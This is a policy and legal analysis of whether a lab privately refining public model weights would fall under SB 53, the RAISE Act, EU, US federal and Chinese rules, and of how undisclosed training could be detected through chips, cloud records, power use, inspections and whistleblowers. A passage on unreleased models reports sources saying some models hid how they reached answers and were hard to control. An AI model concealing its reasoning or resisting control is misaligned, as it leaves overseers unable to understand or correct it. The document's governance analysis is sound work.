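Whether SB 53 would apply to Lab X depends on whose computation counts. The law's definition of a frontier model counts the computation used in the original training run and in later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both describe the total as cumulative. Lab X's total is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first case, well below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the second, where the model appears to qualify.

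But the duties fall on frontier developers, and the law defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and for that model "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold. Lab X used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another company used the rest. Two readings are possible:

- Lab X must itself have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it owes nothing. This follows the words "the person has used". Otherwise, the second half of the definition would add almost nothing to the first.
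- The original developer's computation counts towards Lab X's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to a calculation that includes the original training run. This avoids an odd result in which a frontier model exists but no frontier developer is responsible for it.

The first reading fits the wording better, but the second fits the law's purpose. Third-party modifications caused confusion even before SB 53 passed, when the blog post *More on SB 53* complained that the duty to report on a "substantially modified" model did not say who must have made the modifications. A short amendment could settle both points. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

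| | Lab X adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Lab X adds 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the base's computation | 27% | 300% |
| Total computation | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Is Lab X a provider under the EU guidelines? | Normally not | Yes, with systemic risk, if it places the model on the EU market |
| Is the model a frontier model under SB 53? | No | Yes |
| Is Lab X a frontier developer under SB 53? | No | Only if the original developer's computation counts |

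Even on the second reading, Lab X would not have to send summaries about internal use unless its revenue passed $500 million. A well-funded start-up with a dangerous model but no customers would therefore not have to send them.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in 2025 that the bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of the text with wording modelled on SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The Act probably counts internal use in roughly the same limited way as SB 53, and the borrowed wording may carry over the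 uncertainty about Lab X's computation.

The federal government briefly had a broader rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights and the model's safety test results. The order also covered anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. Companies had to report even models they kept internal, because training triggered the duty.

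In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make these reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The order did not specify whether a company that improved someone else's model should count the original training, so Lab X might not have had to report under it either.

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that officials run something close to one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6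 at the government's request. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The framework gives officials a chance to test powerful models before the public can use them. But the process starts only when a developer comes forward with a planned release, so Lab X could use its model internally for years without giving officials any reason under the framework to examine it.

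### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026, Amodei went further than the pre-release tests he had asked for in July. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation requiring frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

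Evaluators based inside a lab could learn about a model before anyone planned to release it, and could notice if the lab's official account left something out. But they would work only at labs the government had already identified as being at the frontier. Another lab might reach that level with public weights and a much smaller budget, without any evaluators present.

David Sacks repeated his earlier charge of regulatory capture against the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some force, because Anthropic would probably find such rules easier to meet than a small competitor would, though the proposed duties would also restrict Anthropic's own research. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about this draft, which they considered weaker than the main bill already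 there, The Next Web reported. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic accepted that a passage overriding some state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. That passage could matter more for secret development than the rest of the bill, because a broad override might remove SB 53's reports on internal use without an equivalent replacement.

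### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

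The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would create a simpler licensing process for new open-source exports. Existing weights such as GLM-5.2 would therefore remain available to labs everywhere. A Chinese company planning to publish new weights might have to tell the ministry first, which would give officials a chance to object to a dangerous release.

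Export controls are a poor tool for revealing private refinement because they apply only when something crosses a border. If Lab X were in China and used its model only there, it would export nothing. If it were outside China and had downloaded a public Chinese model, the draft would place no duty on its further training of that model.

| Rule | Who is covered | Trigger | What they disclose, and to whom | Does internal use count? |
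|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general duties | Providers of general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Training summary to the public; documentation to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model | Disputed |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Providers above 10²⁵ FLOP | Passing the threshold, or learning that they will | Notice to the Commission; serious incidents to the AI Office | Disputed |
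| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Training for frameworks; deployment for transparency reports | Frameworks and reports to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries to the state | Yes, mainly for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53 | Frameworks to the public; incidents to the state | Probably, as in SB 53 |
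| 2023 federal order (revoked) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; owners of large clusters | Developing a model or planning to; acquiring a cluster | Plans, security and test results to the federal government | Yes |
| 2026 federal framework | Developers that volunteer | A planned release | Access to the model for the federal government | No |
| China's draft controls | Exporters of listed technologies | Export | Licence application to the commerce ministry | No |

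The two main laws also exclude much government activity. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Amodei's worst case, a model that a state secretly trains for its own forces, falls under these exclusions.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

American companies can challenge disclosure laws on two constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and a trade secret is a kind of property that loses its value when published. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak.

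xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used both arguments against another California law, AB 2013. Under that law, according to a bill summary published by CalMatters, developers must post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. It applies to systems released since January 2022. Lab X would owe this documentation if it sold access to its derivative in California, with no compute threshold to protect it, but not if it kept the model internal.

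xAI sued in December 2025, a few days before the duty began. It argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, were valuable secrets that competitors could exploit. It also argued that California was forcing it to speak about its product without a good enough reason. The state replied that the law requires only a high-level summary, which a company can write without revealing anything secret, and that the public has an interest in knowing what a system learned from.

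In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that a summary would expose them, and he was not persuaded that the information would be useless to consumers. He decided only that xAI was unlikely to win on the evidence it had presented. A company would have a stronger case if it identified a particular dataset and showed how a compliant summary would reveal it.

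Older cases support both sides on trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. But it found no taking where a company had submitted data knowing that the government could disclose it, because the company had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell. California could argue that developers that continue to sell there have accepted its disclosure rules in the same way. That argument is weaker for datasets that a company assembled before the state passed AB 2013 in 2024. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the makers could have avoided disclosure by no longer selling in the state.

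Courts are generally more willing to uphold laws that compel businesses to disclose facts than laws that compel them to express opinions. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require businesses to include factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, sided with X Corp. against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the reports would force companies to express views on contested subjects.

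A duty to state how much computation Lab X used, or which public model it started from, should be fairly safe under that distinction. A duty to judge how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to opinion. SB 53 lowers the risk by letting developers write their own frameworks and redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. The summaries it requires on internal use go to the state in confidence, so they need not destroy a trade secret. The AI Act likewise requires the Commission to protect confidential business information.

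## Finding development that nobody has disclosed

The disclosure laws in force all depend on developers to report their own work. If a developer stays silent, an authority has to look for the chips, electricity, money and people the work uses. Most research on how to do this concerns treaties, because governments that agreed to limit AI would want to check on one another. A domestic regulator could use many of the same methods.

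*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for monitoring chips and divides the job into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous models need less computation, yet the proposals concentrate on chips that inspectors already know about.

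### Chips and their owners

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on a handful of companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. With these companies' cooperation, an authority could register each chip at the factory and record where it goes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres. They count fewer than 20 relevant factories and point out that most data centres contain no AI chips.

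A registered chip could also help confirm its own location. A trusted server sends a signal, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. This method needs stronger security than most chips have today. Until chips have it, inspectors would have to visit data centres and count the chips there.

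Researchers tracking chips already sold have to rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

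A complete chip registry could in principle reveal a project of any size, whereas today's estimates identify only the larger owners. A chip with no known owner probably belongs to an ordinary small business, so most leads would be false alarms. The main difficulty is political, because governments and manufacturers would have to agree to track a commercial product for its whole life. Even then, the registry would show that a lab has chips, but not what it trains on them.

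### Cloud customers

If Lab X rents its chips, the cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips are used and for how long. Providers can also have access to the model itself. Fireworks, for example, received Composer 2's updated weights throughout Cursor's reinforcement learning. A rule could require providers to verify customers' identities and report heavy use, but only two of the eight sets of proposals include identity checks.

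Companies that rent out chips charge by use, so their records could reveal a project with a few dozen chips, and would be cheap to collect. The records would not cover a lab that owns its chips. But other customers rent chips to design drugs, forecast the weather or run chatbots, so a low reporting threshold would produce mostly false alarms and give officials a great deal of information about honest companies.

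### Buildings and electricity

Large AI data centres are easy to see from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers look for cooling units with rows of fans, lines of backup generators and an electrical substation, then check permits and company statements. They use the number and size of the cooling units to estimate a site's power, and use the power to estimate how many chips it has. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites this way, and on 3 December 2026 it estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It says it misses many sites under 100 megawatts, and it often can't tell which company is using a site it has found.

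Satellites seem to detect data centres reliably down to about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is very few to judge by, and intelligence agencies may have better tools than they admit to. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

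Smaller data centres look like many other buildings. One using 1 MW needs the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. Electricity records produce false alarms even at 10 MW, because a steady load of that size could belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large university. Anyone can buy satellite images without the owner's consent, but getting electricity records requires the utility company's help.

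### Why private refinement leaves fewer traces

A lab that starts from public weights skips the largest and most visible part of developing a model. Two documented cases show that the amount of work skipped varies widely.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from its own base model, V3. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours and that the further training for R1 took about 147,000, or 5% as much. The main training runs for R1 used 512 chips for less than two weeks in total. During this training, an early version's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights, so another lab could have started from the same model. These figures leave out failed experiments and salaries, and a lab without DeepSeek's experience would probably have needed more attempts.

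For Composer 2, by contrast, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as training the base model. Cursor's estimated 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is still modest compared with the largest training runs.

We can estimate how visible such projects would be. We assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its top speed, and that each chip adds 1.2 kilowatts to a data centre's load, in line with Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 chips. The table shows what different projects would need if they ran for 90 days. It includes the base model and the two versions of Lab X's project from the discussion of EU law.

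| Training | FLOP | H100 chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the sample safety clause | 10²³ | 32 | 0.04 MW |
| Lab X's smaller project | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2,600 | 3 MW |
| The base model, from scratch | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 12 MW |
| Lab X's larger project | 9 × 10²⁵ | 29,000 | 35 MW |

The base model's developer would need a site just large enough for satellites to recognise reliably. Lab X's smaller project would use about a quarter as much power and would probably go unnoticed. These estimates are rough, particularly for reinforcement learning, which tends to use chips less efficiently, but Lab X's power use would have to be three times the estimate to reach 10 MW.

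Further training is also much more common than training a large model from scratch. Hugging Face alone hosts hundreds of thousands of derivative models, and most of their makers have nothing to hide, so an official who learned that a company was training somebody else's model would have no particular reason to investigate. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise from outside, because much of the computation goes into generating answers, as it does when a company serves customers.

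Some treaty proposals try to allow for this. One by Scher and colleagues, among those compared by Koopmanschap and Barten, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and would monitor clusters down to about 16 H100 chips. In principle, that would cover DeepSeek's and Cursor's work, but satellites can't help enforce rules on clusters that small.

### How falling costs move projects below a threshold

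Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Legal thresholds usually count training computation instead, and the amount needed for a given result falls more slowly. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long that amount takes to halve. They range from six to eight months, which is a threefold or fourfold fall each year.

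Suppose Lab X's larger project takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year:

- After one year, the same improvement takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- After two years it takes 10²⁵, which is the EU's line for someone who modifies this particular base.
- After three years it takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Lab X would be well under the line and would need about 1,100 chips and 1.3 MW.

If training computation fell 13-fold a year instead, the project would drop below the EU's line within the first year.

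A fixed threshold is less of a problem if the authority cares only about the most capable models. Developers with the most computing power can use the same efficient methods as smaller developers on a larger scale, so Scher and Thiergart think watching the largest users may be enough. But a model with a specific dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens, remains just as dangerous after a few companies have built more capable models.

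### Inspections and training records

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count its chips and also use "compute accounting" to check for secret training runs. The operator declares what each chip did and when. The inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done. If almost no chip-hours remain, the chips could not also have been used for a secret training run.

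The method is better for enforcing a ban on huge training runs than for finding private refinement. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Even if very good records accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 216,000 chip-hours, more than DeepSeek reported for R1. Inspectors who investigated every gap of that size would mostly find idle chips, crashed programs and faulty meters.

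Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent kinds of check: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could get round the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems, but think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

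In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose secure hardware that could confirm some claims about post-training, including how much reinforcement learning a developer did. This would cover the kind of work Lab X does, but only in data centres that had installed the hardware. Inspections are also expensive and require trained staff, trusted computers and access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Someone also has to tell the inspectors which building to visit.

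### Money and staff

Spending can reveal a large AI company even if it publishes nothing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A project like Lab X's would cost about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used for its own accounts. R1's further training would cost about $294,000 at the same rate. An auditor might notice $11 million at a start-up, but at a company like Anthropic it would be only about a thousandth of that quarter's spending.

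Hiring gives similar clues. A company that recruits specialists in reinforcement learning is probably training something, particularly if those people then stop publishing. Two of the eight sets of proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. But thousands of companies employ such people for ordinary reasons, so investigators could not tell a dangerous project from a customer-service bot by an invoice or a job advertisement. These records are most useful for deciding whom to question. Public accounts and job advertisements cost little to search, but investigators would need a legal power to demand private accounts, and tracking individual researchers would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong.

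### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can learn much more if a company gives them access. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR's researchers about 11 weeks of access to internal data on training, computation and test scores, and had let them interview staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, while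 stressing that this number was very uncertain. Staff polls suggested that people worked up to 12 times as fast with the latest model. METR gave those polls little weight because employees had answered quickly and individual productivity is not the same as the whole company's.

Outsiders could not see much of this. The report covers three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier estimate, published with the released model Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included the unreleased models. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic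 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. If better methods caused it, an authority that watched only chips and electricity would have seen nothing unusual, and compute thresholds would become outdated faster than past trends suggest.

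However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that redactions had affected the report, but it conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable concern, but the public cannot tell whether all the redactions were necessary. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could have read the full version without the risk of helping competitors.

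With this kind of access, an evaluator could find even a very small project if the company's records were complete. False alarms come from misreading those records. Some of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. An evaluation takes a few months of expert time and carries some risk of leaks. Anthropic invited METR, but Lab X would have no reason to invite an evaluator.

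### Reports of stronger unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more capable than their public ones. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources described tests in which some models hid how they had reached their answers and the systems were difficult or at times impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

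The report relied on anonymous sources and did not measure the gap between internal and public models, but METR's account of unreleased models at Anthropic supports the report's main point. Axios also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having stronger models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

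The reports also imply that the gap between the best open-weight model and the best system in existence is longer than the three to seven months measured between public models. If Lab X catches up with the public frontier, it may still be behind the models that the largest companies use internally. Those companies are much easier to watch than Lab X, because everyone knows who they are and hundreds of their employees know what they are building.

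### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a project of any size, including one that uses too few chips to be noticed. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the project. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 30 it is 26%, and with 10 it is just under 10%. Real decisions are not independent, since colleagues influence one another and an employer may choose people for their loyalty. Still, a small team refining a public model is clearly less likely to be reported than a company training one from scratch. A reporting programme is cheap to run, although an employee who reports may lose their career. Some reports will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, so an authority has to check them before acting.

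California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

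An engineer who trains Lab X's model but has no responsibility for risk may fall outside those rules. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected breach of law, but Lab X may not be breaking any law. SB 53's protections also apply only at frontier developers, and it is unclear whether Lab X counts as one.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, including those who turn out to be wrong, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. In some circumstances it also protects people who go to the press. But the report has to concern a breach, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act's duties for AI models apply to internal deployment.

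### The OpenAI dismissals

An employee's position can be uncertain even when the company has asked outsiders to investigate, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed. OpenAI had let METR examine internal records of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It later dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation.

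OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also said it agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor its models and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

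The researchers disputed this. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the reason given was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. Balesni said the reason given was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, their letter says the three coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. It also says that Wang had told an executive about accidentally opening a sensitive email.

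OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Dismissing someone for a serious leak would be legitimate. But the three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that could be true whoever is right about the dismissals. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may safely report to. Evaluators such as METR depend on conversations with staff, so they learn less if employees do not know which conversations could get them fired.

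### What would reveal Lab X

The table covers Lab X's smaller project, which uses about 2,600 chips and 3 MW, and assumes that the lab reports nothing. If Lab X sells access to the model or releases its weights, the public knows that the model exists, and provenance tests may identify its parent model. The table shows whether each source would also reveal the undisclosed training.

| Source | (i) Internal use only | (ii) Selling access | (iii) Releasing weights |
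|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location | Unlikely today; a full registry would show the chips but not the model | The same, though serving many customers takes more chips | The same as for internal use |
| Cloud customer records | Possible if Lab X rents its chips and the provider must report | More likely, since officials know whose records to request | More likely, for the same reason |
| Satellite images and electricity | Unlikely at 3 MW | Unlikely, unless serving customers needs a much larger site | Unlikely |
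| Inspections and training logs | Only if inspectors already know the site | Possible, because the product identifies the company | Possible, if Lab X releases them under its own name |
| Financial and hiring records | Weak evidence | Better, since sales and marketing point to a product | Weak evidence |
| Outside evaluators | Only if Lab X admits them | They can test the service without permission, but need access to see the training | They can examine the weights freely, but need access to see the training |
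| Whistleblowers | The best chance, though small if few people know | Possible, and officials can compare the report with the product | Possible, and experts can compare the report with the weights |

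## Enforcing licences and disclosure duties

Finding out what Lab X has done is useful only if someone can act on it. A developer can sue over a breach of its licence, and a regulator can punish a failure to disclose. Programmers have enforced the GPL in court for about 20 years, and those cases are the best guide to what a licence suit can achieve.

### What a copyright owner can win

The people who sue under the GPL have nearly always owned copyright in some of the code. DLA Piper (2026) notes that copyright holders brought the earlier American cases under GPLv2. An owner can seek damages and an injunction ordering the defendant to stop copying. American owners who registered their work in time can choose statutory damages without having to prove a loss. Courts set these at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, regardless of how many copies were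 made.

The defendant can also lose its licence. Any breach of GPLv2 ends the licence automatically, and every copy the defendant makes afterwards infringes too. But under GPLv3, a first-time offender keeps its licence if it fixes the breach within 30 days of a notice.

Most defendants in open-source licence suits settle. In September 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center filed the first American GPL suit, against Monsoon Multimedia, whose television devices contained BusyBox, a set of small programs. According to FOSS Force, the case ended about a month later, after Monsoon agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Verizon and another company, Xterasys, settled similar suits.

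Westinghouse Digital, a television maker, did not settle the BusyBox suit against it. It had turned its assets over to pay its creditors and stopped defending the case. In 2010 a New York court awarded $90,000 in damages and ordered it to give up the infringing televisions, but a company that has already given up its assets has little reason to care how much it owes.

All these defendants sold products that programmers could buy and take apart. If Lab X uses its model only internally, the copyright owner has no copy of it to show a judge.

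### Whether a buyer can demand the source

Copyright owners may not know about a breach or may not want to sue. Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free software projects, is trying to establish that anyone who buys a product containing GPL code can sue to obtain the source code. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, found Linux and other GPL programs on it, and asked Vizio for the source code. It considered the answers inadequate and sued Vizio in a California court in October 2021.

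The Conservancy argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, made partly for the benefit of buyers, who can therefore enforce it. It wants the source code and no money. Vizio moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law preempted the claim. In 2022 the federal judge sent the case back to state court, finding that the claim contained an "extra element" beyond copyright. The ruling is mildly encouraging for a developer who has no copyright in its weights and must rely on a contract, although the judge decided only which court should hear the case.

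On 4 December 2025, state court judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled that Vizio had a duty to provide the source code, according to FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy Vs Vizio Trial* (2026). On 23 December she ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, holding that GPLv2 does not require a manufacturer to let people reinstall modified code or to keep the device working if they do. *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, celebrated this ruling. The Conservancy called it irrelevant because it had never claimed that devices must keep working after a user modifies them.

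Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that Judge Leal's latest ruling, on 17 February 2026, left both of the Conservancy's main arguments for trial. The first is that buyers can enforce the GPL, which depends partly on disputed evidence about what the licence was meant to do. The second is that Vizio promised the code directly, through an offer in the television's menu that a Conservancy employee accepted. The two sides disagree about who asked for the code and when.

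The court postponed the trial from January 2026 because another trial overran, and later set it for August. In early December, Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". More than five years after the suit began, it is still unsettled whether a buyer can enforce the GPL in California.

A win for the Conservancy against Vizio would help customers who receive a copy of Lab X's model under a copyleft licence. These customers outnumber the copyright owners, and some will look closely at what they bought. The win would not create a claim for people who have received nothing from Lab X. The Conservancy might struggle to prove a financial loss, but Baker Botts notes that the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

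### Thirteen years against Orange

Entr'Ouvert, a small French company, published LASSO, a software library that lets people use one login for several websites. It offered LASSO under GPLv2 and sold separate licences to companies that wanted to avoid the GPL's terms. The telecoms company Orange modified the library, built it into an identity platform and sold the platform to the French state for a public-services website. Entr'Ouvert sued Orange in 2011.

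The Paris Court of Appeal held on 14 February 2024 that Orange distributed the LASSO library when it sold and delivered the web platform to the state. Orange had argued that it had not distributed LASSO, because it was only a contractor for a website its client would run. By the court's reasoning, Lab X would be distributing a GPL model if it supplied the weights to a single government agency.

DLA Piper's *Wake-up call for open source users* (2024) lists the award as €500,000 in compensation, €150,000 for moral harm and €150,000 of Orange's profits. Entr'Ouvert had asked for €4 million. The judges could estimate its lost income because it had quoted Orange prices for a commercial licence, from €80,000 per processor to €3 million for the whole company. A developer that gives its weights away and sells no other licence would have no such prices to show.

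Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024) attributes the 13-year delay to an attempt at mediation and a series of appeals. A court-appointed expert also spent about four and a half years on the technical evidence. The website ran from 2009 to 2016, so Entr'Ouvert won its award eight years after the infringing product went out of use.

The case also showed why a copyright claim is more useful than a contract claim in France. Under EU law, copyright owners can obtain court orders to seize evidence if they first support their claim with reasonably available evidence. A French claimant who sues only for breach of contract cannot have the infringing goods seized. Entr'Ouvert obtained a copy of Orange's source code through a seizure in 2011. A similar order could cover a model on Lab X's own servers, but the original developer would need grounds for suspicion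 and a valid copyright, which it may not have in the model's weights.

### Model terms and the missing lawsuits

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought money or an injunction for a breach of its terms, though some had suspended accounts. The licences on Stable Diffusion's models prohibit most of the ways people use them to make sexual images of others without consent, yet the developers sued none of the many people who made such images. San Francisco's City Attorney eventually sued the owners of several websites offering them, relying on public law rather than the licence.

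Henderson and Lemley think these developers are reluctant to enforce their terms mainly because they might lose. Cost does not explain it, since many of them are among the richest companies in the world. If a developer lost, every later user would know that the terms could not be enforced. Many developers also trained their own models on text and images they had scraped from other people's sites, often in breach of those sites' terms. A ruling that such terms are enforceable would help the people suing them over that scraping.

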